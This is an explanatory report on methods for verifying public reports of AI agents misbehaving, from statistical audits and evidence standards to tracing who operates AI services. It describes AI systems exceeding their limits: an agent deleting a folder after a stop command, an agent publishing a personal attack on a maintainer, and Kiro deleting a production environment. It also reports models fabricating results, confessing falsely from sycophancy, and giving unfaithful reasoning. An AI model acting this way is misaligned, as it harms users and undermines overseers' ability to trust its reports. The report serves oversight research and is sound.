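Several of the deception cases include a confession. In one, an AI system "admitted" that it had invented the results of a trading test to sound authoritative. The user can check whether the results were invented, but the stated motive is much weaker evidence, because a chatbot accused of lying may produce an apology that fits the accusation.

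### How well the model agreed with people

To choose a scoring model, the researchers selected 52 posts. Some showed the behaviours they were looking for, and others had matched the search but were irrelevant. Two experts scored every post, and the researchers averaged their scores. When the two scores differed by more than two points, the experts discussed the post until their scores were closer. Nine language models then scored each post three times.

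The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic gives more weight to large disagreements by squaring them, so scores of 4 and 5 for the same post add 1 to the total disagreement, and scores of 2 and 6 add 16. It then compares that total with the disagreement expected by chance, if each rater had handed out the same set of scores in random order:

kappa = 1 − (actual disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

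A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts scored 0.70, which means that their squared disagreements added up to 30% of what chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus, the highest of the nine models. Four models, including Opus 4.6, reached what statisticians conventionally call "substantial" agreement, four reached "moderate" agreement and one reached "fair" agreement.

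The model's higher score doesn't show that it judges posts better than an expert. The 0.70 compares one person with another, while the 0.77 compares the model with the average of two people, which smooths out some of their individual quirks. The researchers also picked the best of nine models on the same 52 posts, so luck may have raised that model's score a little.

Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent of the nine models from one run to the next, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Kappa also doesn't measure how often a model errs at the threshold for counting a post. A disagreement between scores of 4 and 5 hardly changes kappa, but it determines whether the post is counted.

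### Why a small error rate matters

When almost all posts are irrelevant, even a very accurate model can produce many false alarms. The following calculation is only illustrative, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues did not measure how often their model wrongly passed an irrelevant post.

About 182,500 of the posts that reached the scoring model fell below the threshold. Suppose that roughly this many posts were truly irrelevant, and that the model wrongly gave 0.2% of them a 5 or more:

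182,500 × 0.002 = 365

In that case 365 of the 895 reports, or 41%, would be false, even though the model had handled 99.8% of the irrelevant posts correctly. This percentage depends heavily on the error rate.

| Irrelevant posts wrongly passed | False reports | Share of the 895 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 91 | 10% |
| 0.1% | about 183 | 20% |
| 0.2% | about 365 | 41% |
| 0.4% | about 730 | 82% |

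The true rate can't be above about 0.49%, because at that rate all 895 reports would be false. Some clearly describe real events, so the rate must be lower, but the published test can't show how much lower.

Even if all 52 test posts had been irrelevant, a model with an error rate of 0.2% would have had about a 90% chance of rejecting them all. A perfect score therefore could not reliably distinguish a model that produced 41% false reports from one that produced none. The researchers also chose the 52 posts deliberately. Clear examples are useful for comparing models, but the errors that matter most come from unclear posts, and their number depends on how common such posts are on X.

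### What a random audit would add

An auditor could draw 200 posts at random from the 895 and mix them with posts that scored lower. Two people would then judge them all without seeing the model's scores. If they judged 120 of the 200 to be sound reports, the auditor could estimate that 60% of the 895 were sound, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

Sampling may not be necessary, since one person spending five minutes on each post could read all 895 in about 75 hours. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instead focused their manual review on high-scoring incidents and behaviours that particularly interested them. Reading every post would have taken little effort compared with the rest of the project, and they would have learned far more about their main figure.

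Laboratory work supports the case for reading by hand. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes two automated detectors that gave confident wrong answers in the same project. One reported a dramatic signal that wasn't there, and the other missed a model's response to a harmful situation. Researchers discovered both errors only when they read the transcripts themselves.

Finding out what the Observatory missed is much harder. The cheap screen rejected about 3.2 million posts. If an auditor read 3,000 of these at random and found nothing relevant, the rest could still include about 3,200 relevant posts. The auditor could improve the odds of finding missed posts by sampling more heavily from those rated "medium", where misses are most likely.

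Another method is to start with incidents known from other sources. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. An auditor could check which of these cases people posted about on X during the study period and, for any that the Observatory failed to report, find the step at which its method lost them.

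### Design choices for a successor

The Observatory still relied on X in August 2026, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). A government that funds a successor or builds its own could keep the basic method and change several parts of it.

A government would need two keyword lists, a fixed one for comparing months and a changing one for discovering new problems. AI products appear and change names quickly, and the Observatory's list already includes Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw, which are successive names for one agent. Analysts should add new terms to the changing list as they learn of them, but not to the fixed list, because every addition can raise the count of matching posts.

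The published lists contain only English words. A post in Japanese might still match if it contained a product name, a skull emoji and a screenshot, but the search would miss most complaints in other languages. Translating the lists word for word wouldn't solve this, because people complain in slang. Native speakers should build each language's list from real complaints and test it, and the team should report results for each language separately.

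Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest adding Reddit and GitHub as sources. Programmers on GitHub often paste logs as text, so a successor would have to accept posts there without images or lose some of the best evidence. It would also need to merge reports across sites, since a user may file a bug report and then complain about the same bug on X.

The posts a government should exclude depend on what it is investigating. The Observatory told its model to reject or heavily penalise posts by users who seemed paranoid or conspiratorial. That makes sense in a search for disobedient coding agents, but a health ministry studying how chatbots affect vulnerable people would exclude the cases it most needs to see if it used the same rule.

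A successor should also score the strength of the evidence separately from the seriousness of the behaviour. METR already gives separate ratings for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this. Of its 44 cases, 25 involved both. The Observatory's model also recorded misalignment and covertness separately, so its team could count how many of the 698 incidents involved both, as scheming requires.

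A team should publish counts at several thresholds until it has checked its chosen threshold against human judgement. The Observatory's 698 incidents fall to 182 with a threshold of 6 and to 30 with a threshold of 7. People should read every report that passes the threshold, along with a random sample of those that score 3 or 4. They should also check whether the scoring model is more lenient on posts about its own developer's products, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored posts about Claude.

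The scoring model will eventually need replacing, and a new model may apply the same instructions differently. If the old model finds 300 reports in a month's posts and the new one finds 360 in the same posts, a team that switched without checking would announce a 20% rise caused entirely by the change of model. The team should run both models on several past months and rescore the older posts if the results differ. The Observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Before comparing that figure with the study's, readers would need to know whether the same model and prompt produced both.

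## Verifying a single report

A score of 5 or more on the Observatory's scale means a post looks credible, but its story may still be false. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked into the background of some incidents themselves. For the rest, they relied on the scoring model to reject forged screenshots and exaggerated claims. They suggest contacting the people who posted if a use of the data requires more certainty. An official who wants to act on one report needs to know whether the event happened, which system was involved and what else could explain it.

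### Standards from other fields

The most detailed guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) produced with the University of California, Berkeley. It is for investigators whose findings may reach an international court, so they have to capture a web page in a form a judge could rely on. At a minimum, they save the page's address, its source code and a dated image of the whole page. They should also calculate a hash, a short string of characters that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. They keep the original untouched, work on copies and log everyone who handles the evidence.

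Investigators then examine the source's history and interests, look for signs that someone altered the file, and compare its content with other evidence. OHCHR doesn't require the full procedure every time. A screenshot may be enough for a team's internal notes.

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty scale during the Second World War, and NATO countries still use it to grade raw reports. An analyst gives the source a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if there is no basis for a judgement. The analyst also grades the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can yet judge it. Analysts should choose the two grades separately, because even a reliable source can repeat a false rumour, but in practice they tend to pick matching pairs, such as B2 or C3. When US Army captains interpreted the codes in two different tasks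 in 1975, their answers were inconsistent or ambiguous in about a third of cases.

Most people who post about AI agents have no track record with a monitoring team, and the behaviour they describe may be new. A report's first grade would therefore often be F6, which means only that checking has not started. The scale is more useful if analysts grade the user and the AI system as separate sources. A programmer with a long public record might get a B, while the agent's explanation of why it deleted a file deserves a much lower grade.

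US intelligence analysts write for policymakers, who often have to decide before the facts are clear. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and consider other plausible explanations. They express the likelihood of an event in fixed terms, so that "likely" always means 55% to 80%. They state their confidence separately, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, that combination has confused senior readers. The two are still connected, since it makes little sense to give an event a 99% chance but have low confidence in that figure.

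A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), requires analysts to cite the most original source they can, describe its possible biases, and keep a record of changeable web pages for at least a year. Federal News Network reported that ODNI issued a further standard in December 2024 on citing open-source and AI-generated material, and that the standard calls on agencies to limit sharing of unevaluated open-source data.

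Disinformation researchers usually publish their work, so outsiders can challenge it. Practitioners supported by an EU project on fact-checking standards wrote *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* (2023), known as the ObSINT guidelines. Under these guidelines, investigators should grade their confidence consistently, publish evidence that weakens their conclusions, and describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. The guidelines also recommend review by people from different backgrounds. For an AI report, that could mean one reviewer who knows the product and another who knows how people fake screenshots.

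### From a screenshot to a finding

Suppose a screenshot posted on X shows a programmer typing "stop", a coding agent answering "Stopped", and the agent then deleting a folder. An analyst first saves the post and the picture, as OHCHR recommends, and immediately calculates a hash of the saved copy. The team can later use the hash to prove that its copy hasn't changed, but not to determine whether the user altered the picture before posting it.

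The analyst then looks for the first person to post the report. A search for the image or its exact wording might lead to an older forum thread where the poster admits it was a joke. OHCHR advises investigators to refer to the "first copy found online", because the original may have circulated in a private chat.

The product's name isn't enough to identify the model and version, because one coding product can offer several models. Users can also often change how much the agent may do without permission. Session records and bills are better evidence of the model than the agent's own answer, because models sometimes misidentify themselves. The Observatory recorded a Kimi agent as passing itself off as Claude Opus, but this may have been such a mistake.

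Many coding agents save a log of each session on the user's computer, with the commands, the results and the times. The analyst should contact the programmer openly and ask for this log, along with any instruction files and settings, after the programmer has removed passwords and customers' data. The analyst should start with a neutral question, such as what the programmer was working on, before mentioning any theory. The programmer may refuse because an employer forbids sharing the log, so a refusal doesn't show that the post is false. A log isn't conclusive, since the user could edit it, but forging several hundred consistent entries is much harder than changing one line on a screen.

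Corroboration has to come from a source that doesn't depend on the first one. A colleague who saw the shared folder disappear adds a good deal, but reposts of the screenshot add nothing. The project's public code history may also help, though a programmer can set the date on a code change. The time GitHub received the change is more reliable because GitHub's servers record it. If the analyst finds no trace there, the report could still be true. In a Black Hat security conference presentation, McCarthy (2025) warns that GitHub doesn't log every event publicly, that outside archives have gaps, and that both attackers and defenders delete evidence.

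Before reaching a conclusion, the analyst should write down the competing explanations and what each would lead the team to expect.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The user forged or staged the exchange | No matching log, or an earlier instruction to act this way |
| The command arrived too late | A log in which the deletion starts before "stop" arrives |
| The agent lost the command | A long session whose condensed history leaves out "stop" |
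| The display was wrong | A log that records no deletion, and a folder that still exists |
| The agent disregarded the command | A log in which the agent receives "stop" and then starts a new deletion |

If the log supports the last explanation, the team could write, "The agent very likely deleted the folder after receiving a stop command. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because we read the whole log but could get it only from the user." An official can then see what further evidence would help, such as the company's own record of the session.

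### Why a chat window can't be geolocated

Some of the best checks in conflict monitoring rely on details that the person with the camera can't control. Investigators can compare the hills behind a burning tank with a map, and use the length of the tank's shadow to narrow down the time of day. A screenshot of a chat window has no such details, because the window looks the same everywhere. Anyone can also use a browser's built-in developer tools to rewrite a chatbot's answer on the page before taking the screenshot. Forensic software that looks for edited pixels won't detect this, because the screenshot itself is unedited.

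Analysts can sometimes catch a careless forger by checking the interface. For example, a screenshot supposedly from March might show a menu that the company introduced in May. But a forger who starts with a genuine conversation will get those details right. With a photo, analysts can check the location against a landmark such as a hillside. The closest equivalent for an AI system's behavior is a record that somebody else holds, such as an email in a recipient's inbox or a change on a public server. Agents leave more of these records than chatbots do, since their actions can affect other people's systems.

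### Whether share links can be faked

Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider share links highly reliable because they "cannot be doctored or faked". They are right that a user can't rewrite the chatbot's answer on the shared page, as they could on their own screen, because the page comes from the chatbot company's server. But an analyst still has to check that the address belongs to the company and not to an imitation site.

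But a genuine link can mislead because it may leave out what shaped the conversation. ChatGPT lets users save custom instructions that apply to every chat, and OpenAI says these stay private when a user shares a chat. A prankster could save the instruction "When I say good morning, reply that you have copied yourself to another server." The link would then show the greeting and the alarming reply but not the instruction. Stored memories of earlier chats can influence an answer in the same way, even if no one intends to deceive.

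Criminals have already exploited people's trust in shared chatbot conversations. In December 2025 the security company Huntress described how attackers had got ChatGPT and Grok to produce malware-installing instructions presented as a way to free up space on a Mac. The attackers then promoted real links to these engineered conversations in Google's search results.

| | Share link | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|
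| Can the user alter the answer's text? | Not on the company's page | Yes, within seconds |
| Does it show earlier messages? | Usually, up to the moment of sharing | Only those the user captured |
| Does it show stored instructions? | Not on ChatGPT | Rarely |
| Does it show an agent's actions on a computer? | Rarely | Often |
| Can the user withdraw it? | Yes, so analysts should save it at once | Yes, but copies often survive |

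A share link is therefore strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but weaker evidence of why. An analyst should ask the user for any stored instructions and memories, then send the same messages from a new account. If the alarming answer appears only with the user's stored instructions and memories, they probably caused it.

### When the behaviour won't happen again

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different behaviour. If an agent ignores a stop command in 2% of sessions, an analyst who tries 20 times will probably never see it happen:

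0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If a fault occurs in 2% of sessions, an analyst who runs 20 sessions has a 67% chance of never seeing it. The analyst would need 149 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Failing to reproduce a fault is more informative when the user claims that it happens nearly every time. If the true rate were 90%, the chance of five sessions in a row without the fault would be 1 in 100,000.

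Some services let users turn the randomness down, but this doesn't always remove it. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through an open-weight model at a setting that should have produced identical answers, and got 80 different ones.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst is testing the same system. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 that made it flatter users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later. Anyone who tried to reproduce a complaint about that update in May was testing a different version under the same name. To test an agent, the analyst would also need the same files, tools and websites. A team should therefore record the date, version, settings and number of attempts. If it can't reproduce the behaviour, it should write "not reproduced in 20 attempts" rather than call the original report false.

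Reproducing the reported behavior shows that the system can behave this way under the test conditions. This makes the user's account more plausible, but the user may still have invented the particular event.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

The only incident to score 8 in the Observatory's study left an unusually good public record. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) described at the time. Anyone could read the rejected code, the reply and the blog post, so there was little doubt that the exchange took place.

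It was harder to establish who had decided to write the attack. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructed the account's week from its public activity. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. The pattern is hard to explain as the work of one person at a keyboard. But somebody could have left the agent running and typed a single instruction about Shambaugh, and he acknowledged that its operator might have directed the attack.

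The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine. The Decoder adds that he rotated between models from different developers, so outsiders can't tell from his account alone which model wrote the post.

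He also disclosed the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions, resist intimidation and push back when necessary. It contained no order to attack anyone, and it included a crudely worded instruction not to behave badly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the agent acted outside its instructions and its operator's intentions. The file supports a more limited conclusion, because although a personal attack went beyond anything in the text, the instruction to push back gave the agent some encouragement to respond aggressively.

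The disclosure also came from the agent's anonymous operator, who had a reason to play down his own role, and outsiders have no independent copy of the private messages he sent the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) is filed under an incident title that still includes the word "Allegedly". A fair assessment is that the attack certainly appeared, that an AI agent very likely wrote it, and that the claim that nobody asked for it rests largely on the operator's word.

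News coverage couldn't fill that gap. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, some articles about the case included quotations that an AI system had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. An analyst who counted those articles as corroboration would have added a second AI error to the case file.

### How investigators found people behind Moltbook's agents

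Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Humans could watch but, in theory, only agents could post. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents founding a religion and proposing a private language that humans couldn't read.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, traced three popular screenshots about AI agents communicating in secret. Two led to accounts linked to people promoting AI messaging products. The third showed a post that didn't exist. In all three cases, looking for the original post was more useful than studying the text for signs that an AI wrote it.

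The security company Wiz examined Moltbook and found an exposed database. The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but the database showed only about 17,000 human owners. The site also had no way to verify that an agent was an AI system, so a person could post as one with a simple command. A post's presence on Moltbook was therefore no evidence that an AI system had written it.

The timing of posts provided another clue. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals to check for tasks. The researcher Ning Li reasoned that human prompts would disturb this rhythm. He measured how regularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 0.1, 9, 0.5 and 6.4 hours, which also average four hours, scores about 0.95.

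Li examined six viral phenomena and found that none had clearly begun with an autonomous agent. Three began with accounts whose irregular timing suggested human involvement, one showed a mixed pattern, and two came from accounts with too few posts to classify. Timing can't identify a human author with certainty, because a crash or a posting limit can also disrupt an agent's rhythm, and a person could use a timer to pass as an agent. But Li's results agreed with other evidence, including what the accounts posted and who owned them.

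The degree of human involvement also varies. Someone might write a post by hand, ask an agent to write a manifesto, or merely give the agent a dramatic personality. A regulator investigating fraud may care about all three, while a researcher looking for spontaneous behaviour should exclude at least the first two.

### Scheming or malfunction at AWS

Bollinger and colleagues use the AWS outage of December 2025, in which a coding agent deleted and rebuilt a production environment, to illustrate how loss of control could emerge. In their account, the agent decided by itself that this was the most efficient solution. The *Financial Times* made the story public in February 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, who identified the agent as Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool.

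Amazon disputed this interpretation and blamed user error, specifically access controls that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon also said that the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

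Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions. The newspaper's sources may have had their own motives, and the public can't read the session log. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Excessive permissions explain how the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Engineers sometimes repair cloud systems by deleting and rebuilding them, so the agent could have been using an ordinary technique in the wrong place.

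An analyst would need stronger evidence to call this scheming, such as a log showing that somebody had told Kiro to leave the environment in place, and that Kiro still had this instruction when it acted and then disguised the deletion. No public account describes any of that. On the available evidence, Kiro made a destructive mistake that poor access controls allowed to reach a live system.

A single log often isn't enough to tell whether an agent was confused or scheming, because a confused agent can also give a false account of its work. Repeated tests can help. If the agent is confused, there should be little pattern in who benefits from its errors, and clearer instructions should make them less common. Scheming becomes more plausible if the errors consistently favour one outcome and the agent hides them more often when it has reason to think nobody is checking. These tests usually require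 the product and a copy of its working environment, so an outside team may only be able to conclude that the agent "acted beyond its authority, cause unknown".

### Why a confession proves little

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that affected its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers inserted hints into questions and selected the cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Some products also show users only a summary of the reasoning.

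An AI's explanations after the event are even weaker evidence. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude said it had added two numbers using the school method of carrying the one, but researchers who examined its internal activity found that it had reached the answer differently. Claude had given a standard explanation of addition, and a coding agent may likewise give a standard explanation of why a file was deleted.

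Users also influence a model's confession by how they question it. In a 2023 study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, researchers challenged correct answers by asking the model whether it was sure. An early Claude model wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. Newer models may be less easily swayed, but an angry user who types "You lied to me, didn't you?" is still asking a leading question. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" before deleting a database, a human-sounding motive that nobody could check.

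Analysts can still use these statements as leads. If an agent's reasoning mentions a plan to disable a backup, analysts can search the log for a command that did so. Reasoning written before the act is generally better evidence than an apology afterwards, because the apology may only be agreeing with the user's accusation.

### How much proof each use needs

The deleted-folder case could be used in a monthly trend, a public warning or a prosecution, and each use needs a different level of proof. A team can include reports in a trend without confirming each one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their work to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected reactions to medicines although nobody can guarantee that every report is accurate. The comparison holds if the team regularly checks a random sample and finds that the share of false reports is stable. If that share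 doubles, the trend could rise without any change in the agents' behaviour.

A public warning requires firmer evidence about the particular fault. The team should have at least one case with a full log, plus an independent report or a successful reproduction. It should also ask the company for a response before publishing, and how long it waits depends on the danger. The evidence needed also depends on how much harm a mistaken warning would do. Backing up files before using a particular version takes users little effort, so moderate confidence may be enough to recommend it. Wrongly accusing a named company's product of deceiving customers could cause serious damage, so the team should first be able to rule out a lost command or a faulty display.

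In a legal case, the other side will challenge every step in how the evidence was collected and handled. The team therefore needs the original files, their hashes, a record of who handled them, and a witness who can explain how the team collected them. Investigators with legal powers should also obtain the company's logs, because if the only log comes from the user, the other side can argue that the user changed it. Civil courts in England generally decide on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal conviction requires the court to be sure. What investigators have to prove depends on the law in question. If a company promised customers that its agent would always obey a stop command, investigators may need to show only that the promise was false, not why the agent failed to stop.

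## Mapping deployed systems and tracing who runs them

An official who has verified one agent's misbehaviour still doesn't know how many similar agents are in use or who is responsible for them. The UK AI Security Institute has used public software catalogues to study the first question. Its paper *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026.

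### Counting the tools that agents can use

Most developers connect agents to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* compares it to a universal plug. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which lists its tools in a format that any compatible agent can read. A calendar server, for example, might offer one tool for reading appointments and another for creating them. When a user asks for a meeting on Tuesday, the agent fills in the details for the tool that creates appointments, and the server adds the meeting to the calendar.

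To find these servers, Stein searched GitHub for projects that used the phrase "mcp server" and had at least one star. He added a registry called Smithery and two popular lists, which gave him 73,338 candidates. After he removed duplicates and had a language model check that each entry was a real server, 19,388 remained.

The model also sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's label 81% of the time.

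Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, the main public repositories for JavaScript and Python software. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months, though a chart caption in the Institute's summary gives the starting figure as 24%. Most of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

The 65% figure is based on downloads, which record installations rather than tasks, so it doesn't measure how much of what agents do is action. A company that sets up a coding agent on 100 new virtual machines may add 100 downloads before the agent does any work, while a company that keeps its own copy of a server may use it all day and add none. Stein found download figures for only about a fifth of the servers, and those figures leave out chatbots with built-in connectors.

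Stein also counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has fifteen action tools and five reading tools, installing it adds fifteen action uses, even if the agent only reads web pages. Action tools made up only 36% of published tools when all were counted equally regardless of popularity. The safer conclusion is that developers increasingly installed software that allows agents to act.

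The Institute worked with the Bank of England to count servers that can make payments, and found that the number rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. The figures don't measure how much money agents moved, but the Bank can use them to decide which firms to interview. New servers can also give regulators early warning of features that AI companies later add to their chatbots. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added the same function.

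Stein expects the method to become less informative as general-purpose tools spread, because an agent can use the same browser tool to read the news or buy shares. The method will stop working if agents start writing their own tools as needed.

### Scanning for exposed AI servers

Package downloads also miss most of the models that people run on their own machines with popular programs such as Ollama. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. A scanner can then find it by sending a short request to millions of internet addresses and recording which ones answer.

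In *Silent Brothers*, security researchers at SentinelLABS report that a 293-day scan they ran with the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Just over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

A government would overstate the finding if it reported that 175,000 private AI servers were running. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, and about 23,000 persistent hosts produced most of the activity. Home internet addresses also change, so one computer could appear as several hosts.

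When the scanner queried the hosts, 48% reported that they could call tools. At least 201 gave the model standard instructions to ignore safety limits. But SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. The share whose operators remain unknown must be much larger, because a network label may identify only the internet provider, and an outsider can't ask the provider for a customer's name.

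Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to use a computer to gain access to a program or data when you know you aren't authorised, even if the server has no password. American courts have been fairly tolerant of people who copy public web pages, as in the hiQ case, but that tolerance may not extend to people who access an AI server left open by mistake. A government team should therefore get legal advice before it scans anything.

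The team should also decide how intrusive its queries will be. Recording that a server answered, and which models it lists, is close to observation. Reading the operator's stored instructions is more intrusive, since they may contain business secrets. Sending the model a prompt uses the owner's electricity and, on a server with tools, could change a file or send a message. Guessing a password is plainly breaking in. A cautious team would stop after recording the list of models.

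The team could also buy existing data from a company such as Censys instead of running another scan. If it does scan, it can follow the advice of the University of Michigan researchers who released the scanning tool ZMap in 2013. They recommended that anyone running a scan identify themselves, explain its purpose, limit the traffic it sends and let network owners opt out.

### Procurement notices, registers and job advertisements

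Public bodies leave public records when they buy AI systems. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether councils are letting AI agents handle housing repairs. A contract notice may give the supplier, price and start date. A job advertisement for someone to "supervise our automated repairs assistant" suggests the council expects to use the system, and may describe duties that the contract leaves out.

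An algorithm register can add the system's purpose and how staff check its decisions. The Netherlands has a national register, and US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. In the UK, central government departments must publish records for tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. Compliance has been slow, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee pointed out that there were only 33 records in January 2025.

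A system missing from the register may therefore still be in use. A contract may also be for a system that the council later cancelled, and it may name a reseller but not the model's developer. Suppliers sometimes add AI to software that a council already owns, which may not require a new contract. The regulator can use the documents to draw up a list of councils and ask each one, under freedom-of-information law if necessary, whether residents are using the system and which model it runs on.

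Private firms rarely have to publish contracts, so their job advertisements matter more, although they are easier to misread than contracts. A bank that wants engineers with "experience of AI agents" may be running agents, planning to, or copying its competitors' wording. An advertisement that names a product and a task, such as using a particular agent to review loan applications, is much better evidence.

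### How sanctions trackers find an owner

These records help only when an organisation buys or runs a system under its own name. Investigators who track sanctions evasion are used to companies that operate under other names. They start from something visible, such as a ship or a website, and look for records that connect it to other businesses and eventually to a person.

To find out who runs an AI service, an analyst would begin by saving a copy of its website and looking up the domain registration. Current registrations usually hide the owner's name, but older copies may show it. The analyst would then check which other domains have used the same server, where the payment button leads, and which developer account published the app. The next step would be to search official registers for any company names that turn up, since these may list directors and shareholders.

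The person at the end of this chain is the beneficial owner, who ultimately owns or controls the company. UK companies generally have to register anyone with more than 25% of their shares or votes. US sanctions rules use a different test and apply it at each level of ownership. If a sanctioned person owns half of company A, and company A owns half of company B, the US Treasury treats both companies as sanctioned, even though the person's indirect share of B is only a quarter.

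A front company opens accounts and signs contracts for someone whose identity is hidden. Its registered director may be a nominee, who is paid to lend a name and signature. Some registers don't list owners, and since a 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, EU countries can't give the public unrestricted access to their ownership registers.

Each connection needs its own reliability grade, because a chain of connections is no more reliable than its weakest one. The best test of a connection is how often unrelated services would share the feature it is based on.

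| Connection between two services | Another explanation | Strength on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The same payment account | An agent collects money for several clients | Strong |
| A server that hosts only a few, similar sites | The operators rent from the same specialist host | Fairly strong |
| One site redirects visitors to the other | One operator pays the other for customers | Moderate |
| The same company name at the foot of the page | Somebody used the name without permission | Weak until the company or an official record confirms it |
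| The same page design | One site copied the other, or both bought a template | Weak |

Several weak clues can add up, but only if they are independent. If somebody copies a whole website, the design, text and company name are all copied together, so those three matches count as one clue.

### The companies behind four "nudify" services

"Nudify" services use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, usually without that person's consent. Bellingcat's investigation, *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024), began with four of the largest: Clothoff, Undress, Nudify and DrawNudes.

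Each brand had many near-identical sites at different addresses. Bellingcat used a commercial database of domain records to list the sites, then visited each one. The designs were strikingly similar across brands. Some Undress addresses redirected visitors to Clothoff, and one site with Nudify in its address displayed an Undress banner. Undress and Nudify both named a British firm, Itai Tech, while the other brands at first seemed to have their own companies. The investigators then found older copies of three Clothoff sites in Google's cache that also named Itai Tech.

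Some of the sites shared servers with thousands of unrelated ones, so their hosting records didn't help identify who ran them. But one dedicated server hosted 35 domains with names such as Clothoff and Undress, and most of them had started pointing there on one of two dates in 2023.

The payments connected the services more firmly, because Clothoff and DrawNudes sent cryptocurrency buyers to the same Coinbase account. Clothoff's sales staff, known as dealers, also told customers to buy a particular game key on G2A, a video-game marketplace. The customer then received coins to spend on making images, while the payment company saw an ordinary game sale. G2A suspended the sellers after Bellingcat contacted it.

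One of the two G2A sellers listed a Delaware company whose chief executive was an entrepreneur in Valencia. The other listed a New Zealand company, and the same man held 96 of its 100 shares, according to the register there. This is good evidence that he owned a business whose account was collecting Clothoff's money, but weaker evidence that he ran Clothoff, because the account could have been collecting for somebody else. Bellingcat wrote only that he "may be behind" the network, and he didn't reply to its questions.

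The investigators got less far with other leads. Three of the payment sites named a company in a United Arab Emirates free zone, where the investigators could not look up who had registered it. An AI blog had interviewed Clothoff's supposed chief executive, whose portrait appeared to be AI-generated. Bellingcat drew a diagram of the whole network, with solid lines for verified connections and dashed lines for suspected ones.

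The company names on the sites were the least reliable evidence. Clothoff's main site named an Estonian firm, and Bellingcat identified the firm's owner from the register. A year later he told Bellingcat that the site was using his company's name without permission and that the people behind it were "scammers". His denial is self-interested but plausible, because a gaming site connected to the network had listed the Cyprus affiliate of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which said it had no relationship with any of them.

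Bellingcat had strong evidence that the four services were connected, but much less complete evidence about who controlled them. A regulator could reasonably have used the report to decide whose records to demand. It would have been unfair to penalise the Estonian owner because of a line of text on a website.

### Lawsuits and fines

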